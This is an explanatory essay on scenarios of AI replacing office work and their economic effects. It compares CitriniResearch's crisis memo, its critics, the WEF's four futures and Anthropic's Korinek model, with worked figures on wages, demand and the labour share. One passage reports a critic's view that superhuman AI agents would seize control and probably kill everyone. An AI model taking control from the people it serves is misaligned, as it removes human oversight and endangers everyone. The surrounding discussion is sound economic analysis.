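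Suppose the product manager bought an $800,000 house with a $160,000 deposit and borrowed the rest at 6.5%. Her payments come to about $48,500 a year, or 27% of her $180,000 salary. If she finds another job at half the pay, the payments take 54% of her salary. If she drives for Uber, they exceed her income.

A loan can become riskier before the borrower misses a payment. In the memo, households in 2027 keep paying their mortgages by stopping all optional spending, emptying their retirement accounts and running up credit card debt. The mortgage statistics look fine, but these families are one setback away from default, and their spending cuts are already deepening the recession.

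In June 2028, house prices are 11% lower than a year earlier in San Francisco, 9% lower in Seattle and 8% lower in Austin. An 11% fall leaves the product manager's house worth $712,000. She owes at most $640,000, so she can sell it and repay the bank. For borrowers with deposits like hers, widespread losses would require prices to fall by more than 20%. That could happen, because many people would be selling at once and the likely buyers work in the same threatened jobs. CitriniResearch accepts that there is not yet a full mortgage crisis in June 2028, and worries mainly about where prices are heading.

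### Two bills and no law

The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates and buy bad loans, which might calm the financial markets. But cheaper borrowing won't lead any employer to rehire a product manager for $180,000 a year if an AI agent does the same work for $200 a month.

The government could support people directly, but it is losing revenue. By early 2028, federal receipts are 12% below official projections. This figure fits the rest of the scenario well. Taxes on labour raise two thirds of federal revenue, according to Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*. When the labour share falls from 56% to 46%, it loses about 18% of its value, and 18% of two thirds is 12%. (This assumes that total output matches the projections and other taxes bring in no more than before. A recession would make the shortfall larger, while higher taxes on AI profits would make it smaller.)

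Politicians in the memo discuss two bills. The Transition Economy Act would send money to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on the computing used to run AI. The more radical Shared AI Prosperity Act would pay the public a share of the income from AI as dividends, through something between a national investment fund and a royalty.

Neither has passed by June 2028. Conservatives call the payments Marxism and warn that taxing computing would let China take the lead. The left suspects that AI companies are helping to write the tax in their favour. Investors have begun to doubt the bonds of states that depend on income tax, most of them Democratic, so the parties also argue over whom to rescue. A presidential election is a few months away. A movement called Occupy Silicon Valley blocks the entrances to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

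Drago and Laine fear that leaders will neglect citizens they no longer need. In CitriniResearch's scenario, leaders still need votes and the administration recognises the problem early, but the parties can't agree on a solution before things get worse. The plot depends on this failure, because payments to displaced workers would let them spend again and weaken the spiral, even if none of them found a new job. CitriniResearch says that the United States won't default, because it borrows in the currency it prints.

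Congress approved a bank rescue within weeks in 2008 and large relief payments within weeks in 2020. CitriniResearch answers that people accepted the pandemic deficits because they knew the pandemic would end, while workers displaced by AI may never get their old incomes back. That is a good reason to expect a fight over permanent payments, but it is less clear why Congress would not pass even temporary relief in the seven months after a crash, with an election coming.

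### Shah's remedy

Shah's political forecast is more hopeful than the memo. He expects both parties to move left on redistribution while continuing to fight over cultural issues, according to the podcast Hidden Forces, which interviewed him for *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*. One of his two companion essays to the memo, the third part of the series, proposes a set of policies called the American Prosperity Compact.

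According to *The Compact Is the Cage*, the plan includes a tax on the value companies add, which would raise money even if they employed nobody. A displacement tax would rise as a company replaced workers with AI. The proceeds would support people who lost their jobs and finance an American AI Dividend Fund that paid every citizen. Shah also wants to relax occupational licensing and build more energy supply, so that people can start businesses more easily.

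The critic likes only this last part, and argues that companies would leave the country to avoid the taxes. Shah concedes that the plan needs more international coordination. The critic also fears that tax rules would ruin small firms that can't afford specialist lawyers. But a new company with two employees and a lot of AI has not replaced anyone, so a displacement tax might not apply to it. The greater problem may be that this company could then undercut an older rival that pays the tax, and the rival's workers would lose their jobs anyway.

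The critic's last objection is that whoever controls the fund would have power over everyone who lives on it. Shah modelled the fund on Alaska's oil fund. Alaska's annual dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to a bill from the Office of Senator Sanders that would create a real AI wealth fund. People could hardly rely on such a payment as their main income unless the law guaranteed a minimum.

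### The figures for June 2028

Two days after the memo came out, Shah described a smaller shock. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he suggested that companies might cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. If white-collar workers hold half of all jobs, that is 2.5% of employment. Unemployment was a little over 4% at the time, so it would rise to just under 7% if none of those laid off found other work.

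For unemployment to rise from there to 10.2%, every 100 of these layoffs would have to directly cause nearly 60 others, which would cause further layoffs at the same rate. A spiral of that strength eventually dies out, so the memo's unemployment figure requires a strong spiral but not one without a brake. The spiral would have to be stronger still if many displaced workers drove for Uber, because they would count as employed in the statistics.

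The fall in the labour share is harder to explain. In CitriniResearch's figures, it dropped by 8 percentage points in the fifty years to 2024, then by 10 points in the next four. As a rough estimate using the formula from Korinek and colleagues, the 10-point fall would require AI to be involved in about 36% of the economy's work, three times as much as in their example, if half of all AI use replaces workers and no new human tasks appear. If all AI use replaced workers, 18% would be enough.

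A 38% fall would take the S&P 500 to about 5,000, roughly its level in early 2024. CitriniResearch thinks it could fall to 3,500 if the mortgage market breaks. Yet if labour's share of income has fallen to 46%, owners' share has risen from 44% to 54%. Shares could still lose value if most of that income went to AI laboratories outside the index, or if companies had to spend it on replacing outdated chips. Investors might also expect the government to tax it away, but in the memo Congress can't agree on a tax.

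## February and March 2026: the market fall and the objections to Citrini

Several of the companies named in CitriniResearch's memo lost value on Monday 23 February 2026, the first trading day after publication, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. The memo's scenario set the stock market crash in November 2027. The social media post that launched the memo got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). "Now a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin," the strategist Michael O'Rourke said of the market in Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

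President Trump had also given investors bad news on Saturday by raising a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, listed the tariff increase first among the reasons for the fall, followed by continuing fears about AI, and didn't mention CitriniResearch. In CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*, the analyst Adam Crisafulli gave AI as the main reason.

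Individual share prices are more informative than the index because some companies had news of their own. The figures below come from Choe, *Stock Market Update*, and a reader's comment on CitriniResearch's memo.

| Company | Change on 23 February | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
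| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that looks for security flaws |
| KKR | −8.9% | Blue Owl, another investment firm, had restricted withdrawals |
| American Express | −7.2% | |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | A snowstorm had cancelled thousands of flights |

IBM's stock had its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic's announcement explains that at least as well as the memo does. The memo's effect is clearest for American Express, DoorDash and Mastercard. CitriniResearch had described how each would lose business, and their shares fell five or six percentage points further than the index without any comparable news.

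Even so, investors probably didn't learn much from the memo. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics blogger Noah Smith found it hard to believe that the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had never considered AI. He thought traders had all got scared at once and sold whatever stocks the memo named. Traders were already nervous, and on 12 February, ten days before the memo came out, the S&P 500 had fallen 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt (Choe 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

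The fall in the index also implies that investors changed their minds only slightly. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,910 before the memo, and in the scenario it is near 5,000 in June 2028, 28% lower. If an investor who had expected the index to stay flat read the memo and decided that its ending was 4 percentage points more likely than before, that alone would justify a fall of about 1%. StationLM reported that by the end of the week a prediction market gave the scenario a probability of 11.6%, within van Geelen's own range of 10 to 15%.

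Van Geelen said the memo had given worried investors a starting point. Oninvest reported that his firm had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express.

### How fast companies adopt AI

Two days after the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published the fullest reply from Wall Street, Frank Flight's *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight's main objection was that even if AI can improve itself, companies still need time to buy it, connect it to their systems and reorganise around it.

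New technology usually spreads along an S-curve. Adoption is slow while the technology is expensive, speeds up as costs fall, and slows again once the people who gain most from it have it. As examples, Linas writes in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that online shopping took fifteen years to reach 5% of American retail sales, and that smartphones, which didn't require companies to change their budgets or computer systems, took about five years to reach most people.

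An S-curve can still be steep. Suppose AI's share of the economy's work will level off at 40%. On a standard S-curve, going from 4% to 36% in ten years requires early growth of about 55% a year. Doing it in two years requires the share to grow about ninefold a year at first. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a share of 36% would be enough to produce the memo's fall in labour's income. The scenario could therefore happen without AI doing all the work, but only if AI's share grew far faster early on than online shopping or smartphones ever did.

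Citadel Securities examined a regular survey of how often American adults use AI. Flight reasoned that if mass layoffs were close, growth in the share of people using it every day at work should be accelerating, but the share was "unexpectedly stable". Job advertisements for software engineers had also risen 11% in a year, although programming was the work AI did best.

Van Geelen's point that AI can do more and more for each user fairly answers the survey, because someone who asks AI to polish one email a day and someone who gives it a week's programming both count as daily users. The advertisements are harder for him to explain, but they describe only early 2026, and CitriniResearch had written that the feedback loops had "not begun".

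He also conceded that fast improvement doesn't imply fast adoption, calling this "extremely true", and said the process might take five or seven years. But he thought the best rebuttal was the investor Gavin Baker's argument that the world is short of electricity and chips.

Flight makes the same argument in terms of prices. Replacing office workers would take far more computing than the world now uses. Competition among companies would raise the price of computing, and they would stop replacing people at any task where computing costs more than a person.

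In the memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, replaces a product manager on $180,000. The price of computing would have to rise 75-fold before she was cheaper, or about 19-fold if she would accept the $45,000 she earns driving for Uber. But $200 a month may be too low if every company wants such agents at once. In StationLM's transcript, van Geelen says that the cost of a given mental task had fallen perhaps 10 to 30 times in a year, which would offset much of the shortage of computing power. The shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt the date of June 2028, but a weaker reason to doubt that the layoffs would ever come, since companies can build more chips and power plants.

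### Can output rise while demand collapses?

Flight's most serious charge is that the memo contradicts basic accounting by describing output that grows while total demand collapses. GDP measures everything a country produces, but it also equals total spending by households, companies that invest, governments and foreign buyers, minus what the country spends on imports. If measured output rises, this total must rise too, so at least one of these groups must be spending more.

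This is a strong objection to Ghost GDP, the output that supposedly never reaches households. If the owner of the chips in North Dakota sells $1 billion of work, customers have paid $1 billion for it, and somebody has received that money as wages, profit or sales, though some of it may then sit in a bank account. The objection doesn't rule out the narrower claim that the people who receive the money spend less of it than office workers did.

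The objection is weaker against the memo's plot. In the memo, GDP grows quickly in 2026, while companies spend heavily on data centres, but by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row. Output and demand fall together, as in any recession, and the accounts balance. Balanced accounts don't guarantee that buyers will want everything the economy can produce. When they don't, unsold goods pile up for a while (statisticians count these as investment), and then companies produce less.

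In its account of early 2028, after the recession and the crash, CitriniResearch writes that "the output is still there" but no longer passes through households. This might mean the economy could still produce as much as before if it had customers, but then the claim is wrong, because goods that nobody makes are not output. It might instead mean GDP is still high after falling a little from a peak. If GDP grew 5% and then shrank 2%, it would be about 3% higher than at the start.

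The second reading fits the memo's tax figures better. The previous section showed that a fall in the labour share from 56% to 46% explains the 12% shortfall in federal revenue if total output is close to official projections. The second reading also fits the claim that productivity is surging, since output per hour rises when hours fall faster than output. But if output is close to projections, someone is buying it, so the crisis is mainly about who receives the income, and CitriniResearch needs another reason for a deep slump.

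### Where $30 million goes

The memo's example company illustrates how large the loss of demand might be. It cuts its wage bill by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI. If its sales stay the same, its owners gain the remaining $15 million.

Suppose, using invented rates for illustration, that workers spend 90% of their pay, owners spend 40% of their profit, and AI suppliers spend everything they receive on staff, chips and buildings. Workers then spend $27 million less, AI suppliers spend $15 million more and owners spend $6 million more, so total demand falls by $6 million. If owners spent or invested 80% of their profit, total demand wouldn't fall.

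The table changes one or two assumptions at a time, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

| Case | Workers | AI suppliers | Owners or customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | −27 | +15 | +6 | −6 |
| Owners spend 80% | −27 | +15 | +12 | 0 |
| A third of the AI money goes abroad and stays there | −27 | +10 | +6 | −11 |
| Government moves $12m of the extra profit to the workers | −16.2 | +15 | +1.2 | 0 |
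| Company gives its $15m saving to customers as lower prices | −27 | +15 | +13.5 | +1.5 |
| AI costs only $2.1m, and owners keep the saving | −27 | +2.1 | +11.2 | −13.7 |
| AI costs only $2.1m, and customers get the saving | −27 | +2.1 | +25.1 | +0.2 |

On the starting assumptions, demand falls by 20 cents for each dollar of lost wages. In the memo, labour loses 10% of national income, so the direct loss of demand would be about 2% of GDP. If falling sales at other companies then reduced demand by the same amount again, the total would be 4%. That would be a serious recession if it happened at once, but central banks and governments have often dealt with a loss of that size spread over four years.

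The third row matters for the United States because many of the chips come from Taiwan, and money that leaves the country creates demand abroad rather than for American businesses such as restaurants. In the memo, Taiwan and South Korea prosper while the United States suffers.

Lower prices are the main reason many economists expected no slump. In the fifth row, customers pay the company $15 million less and spend 90% of that money on other things. Measured at the old prices, total demand rises. Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that people whose own jobs are safe would buy more as prices fell. He could not think of a case in which a new technology had caused a crisis by disrupting industries. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

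The last two rows follow from an objection by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*. Zvi argues that nobody would replace $100 of labour with $70 of AI for long, because the cost would soon fall to $7 and then to 70 cents. At $7, the company in the example pays $2.1 million for AI that does $30 million of work. Zvi concludes that almost all of the saving reaches consumers. If it does, demand holds up. But if companies face little competition and keep the saving, very cheap AI makes the loss of demand more than twice as large, because the AI suppliers have less money to spend. The effect on demand therefore depends heavily on competition, which CitriniResearch expects to be fierce among software suppliers and delivery apps.

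Falling prices also help people with debts much less. Suppose the product manager keeps her job, and her pay and all prices fall by 15%. Her salary is now $153,000, but her mortgage still costs $48,500 a year. Leaving taxes aside, the rest of her salary buys about 6% less than before. So a general fall in wages and prices isn't harmless in a country with $13 trillion of mortgages, even if the two fall equally.

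Linas questions who would lose their jobs. The CitriniResearch memo switches between discussing office workers, who hold half of all jobs, and the top tenth of earners, who do half of all spending. An administrative coordinator on $55,000 is an office worker but not a top earner. If AI replaces coordinators before executives, spending falls by less than the memo assumes.

### Would the government let it happen?

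Citadel Securities lists what a lasting slump would require: faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment and no limit on computing. Almost complete replacement is too strict a condition, because the United States has had deep recessions without it, and a family can lose its house in two bad years. The condition that most critics found hard to accept is that the government would do nothing.

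Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "science fiction". According to GMT8 Press (2026), he said that the idea that AI will destroy jobs because it is efficient goes against basic economic principles. Two centuries of evidence support this as a claim about total employment in the long run. But efficient machines have destroyed many particular jobs, and the memo covers a period of only two years.

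The economist Tyler Cowen told readers that little in CitriniResearch's memo rested on sound macroeconomics, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Noah Smith complained in Noahpinion that the memo has no explicit model, so readers can't tell why its economy crashes. He thinks AI might well take people's jobs but probably won't crash the economy, and that governments know what to do if it does.

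Zvi says the government could send people money now and repair the tax system later, and the Federal Reserve could create the money if necessary. During the pandemic this caused inflation, because people had more money while the economy produced less. In the memo, AI lets the economy produce much more, but there aren't enough customers. Zvi doesn't worry about falling tax revenue either, as long as the government can tax whatever it wants. A commenter doubts that it can, since AI companies can move profits to tax havens more easily than workers can move wages.

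This seems right about the size of the problem. In the example, payments of about $6.7 million to the displaced workers would replace the missing $6 million of demand, even if the government borrowed all the money. The difficulty is political, and CitriniResearch's answer was that Congress would argue for too long. Linas finds this inconsistent, because ten per cent unemployment among professionals in big cities would alarm politicians more than almost anything else, and Congress and the administration spent roughly $5 trillion within months during the pandemic. Such payments could stop the spiral without restoring the product manager's career or her $180,000 salary.

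Zvi's larger objection is that the memo focuses on the wrong risk. In its scenario, AI systems by 2028 are smarter than nearly all people, work much faster, and make most decisions. Zvi expects such systems to take control and probably kill everyone, which would make mortgage defaults a minor concern. The memo leaves this risk out by assuming that the agents remain loyal to their users.

### A boom, or a slower crisis

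Several writers answered with their own scenarios. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* accepts that software companies already face pressure on their prices and that Indian technology companies lost roughly $50 billion of market value in February. But it describes a much more hopeful 2028. In *Contra Citrini7*, Loeber also thinks a good outcome is much more likely, and begins by discussing how slowly institutions change.

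Zvi describes how a boom could create jobs. AI agents make it cheap to start a business, find customers and handle deliveries. Consumers save time and money, and spend some of the savings on things they couldn't afford before, such as a personal chef. Flight points to a rise in new business applications. It also cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week by now, but people chose to consume more instead.

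Van Geelen replied on the podcast that people had to help make the things that satisfied those new wants, and this may not be true of AI that improves itself. If customers insist on human personal chefs, for example, there will be work for people who lose office jobs, but the more of them who apply, the less it will pay. The economy could boom and unemployment could stay low while many former product managers earn far less than they used to.

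Linas's alternative is a crisis that nobody notices, dated 2035 rather than 2028. GDP grows by 2 or 3% a year, share prices rise, and unemployment goes up by only a point or two over five years, but most of the gains go to owners. The same fall in the labour share, from 56% to 46%, affects total pay very differently depending on how long it takes. If the economy grows 2.5% a year, total pay drops by about 9% when the fall takes four years. When it takes ten, total pay rises by about 5%, or half a per cent a year, most of which could go to additional workers rather than higher pay per worker.

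Something similar happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Economists call this the Engels' pause. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote about it to the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who argued that a more nuanced account could support the memo's scenario. Robert Allen, the economist who named the pause, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s.

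Linas also argues that falling sales would slow the displacement spiral, because a company that lost a fifth of its sales would cut its AI budget along with everything else. That would hurt AI suppliers, but it wouldn't protect jobs. If the example company cut both budgets by a fifth, its AI spending would fall from $20 million to $16 million, and its staff spending from $70 million to $56 million.

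Linas worries more about the slow version than the fast one, because governments respond to emergencies but might never respond to a gradual change. Workers would probably still prefer the slow version, because retirements could replace many layoffs and the remaining workers would have time to retrain or save. Young people looking for a first job would be the most exposed, as in Laine's story.

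## 2026: scenario sets from the World Economic Forum and Anthropic

CitriniResearch's memo describes only one scenario, so readers can't tell whether the economy in it would still shrink if, for example, Congress acted in time. A set of scenarios can help with this because its writers vary a few assumptions and compare the results. If two scenarios differ in only one assumption, that assumption explains why they end differently.

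Governments use such scenario sets to test policies. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) describes the scenarios in its *AI Scenarios 2030* as tools for exploring uncertainty and warns that the real future may combine parts of several.

### Four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) came out in January, a month before CitriniResearch's memo. It varies two things, the speed at which AI improves and the share of workers who have the skills to use it:

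| | Many workers have AI skills | Few workers have AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves exponentially | Supercharged Progress: many occupations disappear, but new ones grow quickly | The Age of Displacement: companies automate faster than people can retrain |
| AI improves gradually | Co-Pilot Economy: most people work alongside AI | Stalled Progress: a few companies and regions gain, and the rest fall behind |

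The Age of Displacement is the economy-centred scenario of the four. Automating a job has become much cheaper than retraining the person who does it. Technology performs more than half of all tasks, and close to 90% in the most exposed industries. Displaced workers crowd into care work and gig work, which can't absorb them all. A handful of "state-like companies" control the leading models, the computing power and the data, so they set the price of automation. Some governments try to slow automation, but competition makes this politically impossible. Tax revenue shrinks while more people need help.

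In Supercharged Progress, AI improves just as fast, and well-prepared countries avoid mass unemployment, but wages still plummet in most industries. In the World Economic Forum's account, training therefore protects jobs much better than pay.

The two fast scenarios also differ in competition, which the grid does not show. Open-source models keep AI agents cheap in Supercharged Progress, while a few companies set the price in The Age of Displacement. Better skills may therefore explain only part of the better outcome. The World Economic Forum also did not base its scenarios on equations. It marks unemployment, wages and profits with arrows that it calls illustrative, so nobody can calculate how much training it would take to get from one future to the other.

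### Anthropic's model: production and pay

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published the model by Korinek and colleagues, which has equations and covers the United States from 2026 to the start of 2030. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI's effects.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers are managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62% of employment, and AI can take over some of their tasks. AI can't do the work of everyone else, such as builders, cooks and drivers, because the model doesn't include robots. This division is crude, since nurses count as cognitive workers, although Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page introducing the model, gives nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

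Five numbers describe AI in the model. Four appeared earlier: the share of tasks AI affects (m), diffusion (d), the share of AI use that replaces a worker (ψ), and the number of new human tasks for each automated one (ρ). The fifth, a, measures on a logarithmic scale how much cheaper AI makes a task. When a is 0.45, the same money buys about 57% more work.

AI then raises the economy's overall productivity by roughly

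0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI. If AI affects 30% of tasks, firms use it 40% of the time, and a is 0.45, productivity rises by about 3%.

How much of this gain reaches workers depends on how quickly the economy can add capital, meaning computers, buildings and machines. Automation makes firms want more capital. If investors can supply it without demanding a higher return, workers get the whole gain, because their labour is the only thing that stays scarce. If capital is slow to arrive, its owners can charge more for what they have. The average wage changes by roughly

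m × d × a − 2/3 × (the rise in the rent on capital)

In the example, the first term would raise wages by 5.5%, but the rent on capital rises by 4.6%, which leaves workers with a gain of about 1.9%. The number of tasks people lose isn't in the formula. It affects wages only because automating more tasks increases demand for capital, which raises the rent.

Workers outside cognitive jobs benefit because demand for their work rises as the economy grows. Their employment grows by roughly the rise in output minus half the rise in wages. If output rises by 10% and wages by 4%, employers want about 8% more builders, cooks and drivers. In the model, AI does not change the size of the labour force, so the extra workers have to come from cognitive jobs, which shrink by about 5%.

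### Innovation

AI can also speed up research. In the model, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is

ν × R × A^(−2.86)

where R is research spending, A is the existing stock of ideas, and ν is a constant. The negative exponent means that each discovery makes the next one harder. A country that spends a fixed share of its income on research will spend 5% more if AI makes it 5% richer. That raises the growth of ideas by at most a twentieth, from 1% a year to 1.05%, for example.

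Innovation hardly matters in any of the three scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This is because Korinek and colleagues built the model so that new ideas never improve AI itself. Self-improving AI could speed up automation a great deal, but the model's users have to add this effect themselves by choosing a larger m or a. Anthropic acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, and that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress.

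### Losing a job and finding another

If wages adjusted immediately and people could change occupation overnight, automation would cause no extra unemployment. Two obstacles prevent this in the model.

One is that pay for cognitive work falls slowly. Each year it falls half of the remaining distance to the level at which everyone in the group would have a job. While pay is above that level, employers lay people off.

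The other is that changing occupation is hard. A software engineer can't become an electrician next month. The model therefore discounts job search outside a worker's own group. In normal times, 100 unemployed cognitive workers who look for other kinds of work have the same effect on hiring as 17 job seekers already in those fields. Korinek and colleagues reduce the 17 to 8 in their middle scenario and 4 in the extreme one. They have some evidence for a lower number, since unemployed managers and professionals leave cognitive work much less often than sales and office staff do. But AI hasn't yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure the effect properly.

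### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI can affect 14% of the economy's tasks, and firms use it 10% of the time when those tasks arise, so AI is involved in 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and the 10% is a judgement based on government surveys of businesses.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
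|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
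| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay for cognitive workers, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay for other workers, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over several years, and few people would notice. In the substantial one, the economy grows faster than it did at the height of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment stays low by historical standards.

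In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, AI does 30% of all work, equal to almost half of what cognitive workers do today. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Electricians earn a third more than they would without AI, because demand for physical work is much higher and only people can do it. This wage gain depends heavily on leaving robots out of the forecast.

AI's share of all work has to grow about 2.4-fold every year to get from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. The substantial scenario needs about 1.9-fold growth and the modest one 1.35-fold. Because m and d are always multiplied together, very capable AI that spreads slowly has the same effect as weaker AI that spreads fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects something like the slow spread of very capable AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).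 If AI could do half of all tasks but diffusion reached only 20%, it would be involved in 10% of the economy's work, less than in the substantial scenario.

### Which assumptions matter most

The three scenarios change all the assumptions at once, so comparing them doesn't show which assumption contributes most to the damage. The next table uses the equations to separate the effects, starting from the extreme scenario and replacing one assumption at a time with its modest value. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, which has little effect on the labour share.

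| Extreme scenario, except that | Labour share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 45% |
| Diffusion reaches only 20% | 55% |
| AI affects only 20% of tasks | 54% |
| Only half of AI use replaces workers | 51% |
| One new human task appears for every two automated | 55% |
| AI raises productivity on its tasks by only 35% | 41% |

Either slow adoption or a normal supply of new tasks alone would prevent about two thirds of the fall in the labour share. History gives some reason to expect new tasks. By one estimate that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and appeared about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. In the extreme scenario, they are assumed to stop appearing.

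In the last row, less impressive AI surprisingly leaves workers with a smaller share, and the average wage is about 9% lower than without AI. As with the $99 contract review, workers lose the whole wage bill for a task however little the switch saves, and a small saving adds too little growth to make up for that loss. A scenario of elite entrenchment therefore doesn't need brilliant AI, since AI that is slightly cheaper than a person, and that firms use everywhere, would do more harm to wages.

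### Capital and slow-moving wages

Korinek and colleagues tested two other assumptions themselves. One is how readily investors supply more capital when the rent on it goes up. These are their results for the extreme scenario:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in rent | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (their choice) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
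| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

So the average worker gains or loses depending on how fast the country can build up capital. The choice of 3% looks optimistic for so short a period. It makes the capital stock in 2030 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra amount is worth nearly two years of GDP, or roughly $65 trillion. In CitriniResearch's memo, the largest cloud companies spend up to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. At that rate, they would take about eighty years to spend $65 trillion.

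Korinek and colleagues concede that 3% is more than normal saving would provide over five years. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors worldwide can finance and companies can build in a year or two. But even the 1% row requires extra capital worth more than a year of GDP. Unless foreign investors pay for most of it, falling wages seem more likely in the extreme scenario than the main results suggest.

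The other test varies how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay for cognitive work could fall freely, it would drop by 42%, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly moved, those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8% more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The headline figure of nearly one in five unemployed assumes a speed of adjustment between these two. Unemployment alone would therefore be a poor measure of the harm AI was doing.

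### What Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. Korinek and colleagues turned the answers into numbers for the model. The typical respondent's answers imply that in 2030 GDP will be 8.6% higher than it would be without AI and unemployment will be 4.6%. This is very close to the substantial scenario.

Respondents disagreed widely. 52% expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. 39% expect it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, and 40% think it never will. About 30% think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% think it at least halves the time those tasks take. According to Anthropic, around a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

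The close match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers didn't ask respondents to forecast GDP or unemployment. The survey also didn't cover new human tasks, the supply of capital or how fast pay adjusts, so the researchers took these values from the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed to calculate the results.

The results also depended on how the questions were worded. Respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to Nobel-level science, and said when AI would be able to do each. Cognitive workers' answers imply that AI will be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. But when they were asked what share of their own working hours would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they could, their median answer was 27%. Using that figure in the model would mean AI affects about 17% of the economy's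 tasks, less than in the modest scenario. People seem to expect AI to replace other people's work more than their own.

### The same labour share with opposite endings

The extreme scenario and CitriniResearch's memo have similar amounts of unemployment and leave workers with a similar share of income. In other ways they are almost opposites:

| | Anthropic's extreme scenario | CitriniResearch |
|---|---|---|
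| Labour share | 60% to 45% by 2030 | 56% to 46% by 2028 |
| Unemployment | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Output | Up by about 40% from mid-2026 | In recession by mid-2027 |
| Pay outside office work | Rises by a third, compared with no AI | Falls |
| Output growth needed to keep total pay from falling | 33% | 22% |

The last row is based on total pay, which is the labour share multiplied by output. If the share falls from 60% to 45%, output has to grow by 33% (60/45 ≈ 1.33) for total pay to stay the same. If the share falls from 56% to 46%, output has to grow by 22% (56/46 ≈ 1.22). Over the memo's four years, that 22% is about 5% a year, roughly twice the normal rate. In a recession, output falls along with the labour share, so total pay falls.

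In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total pay is almost the same. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Gains for builders and electricians roughly offset losses for cognitive workers, whose total pay is 31% lower.

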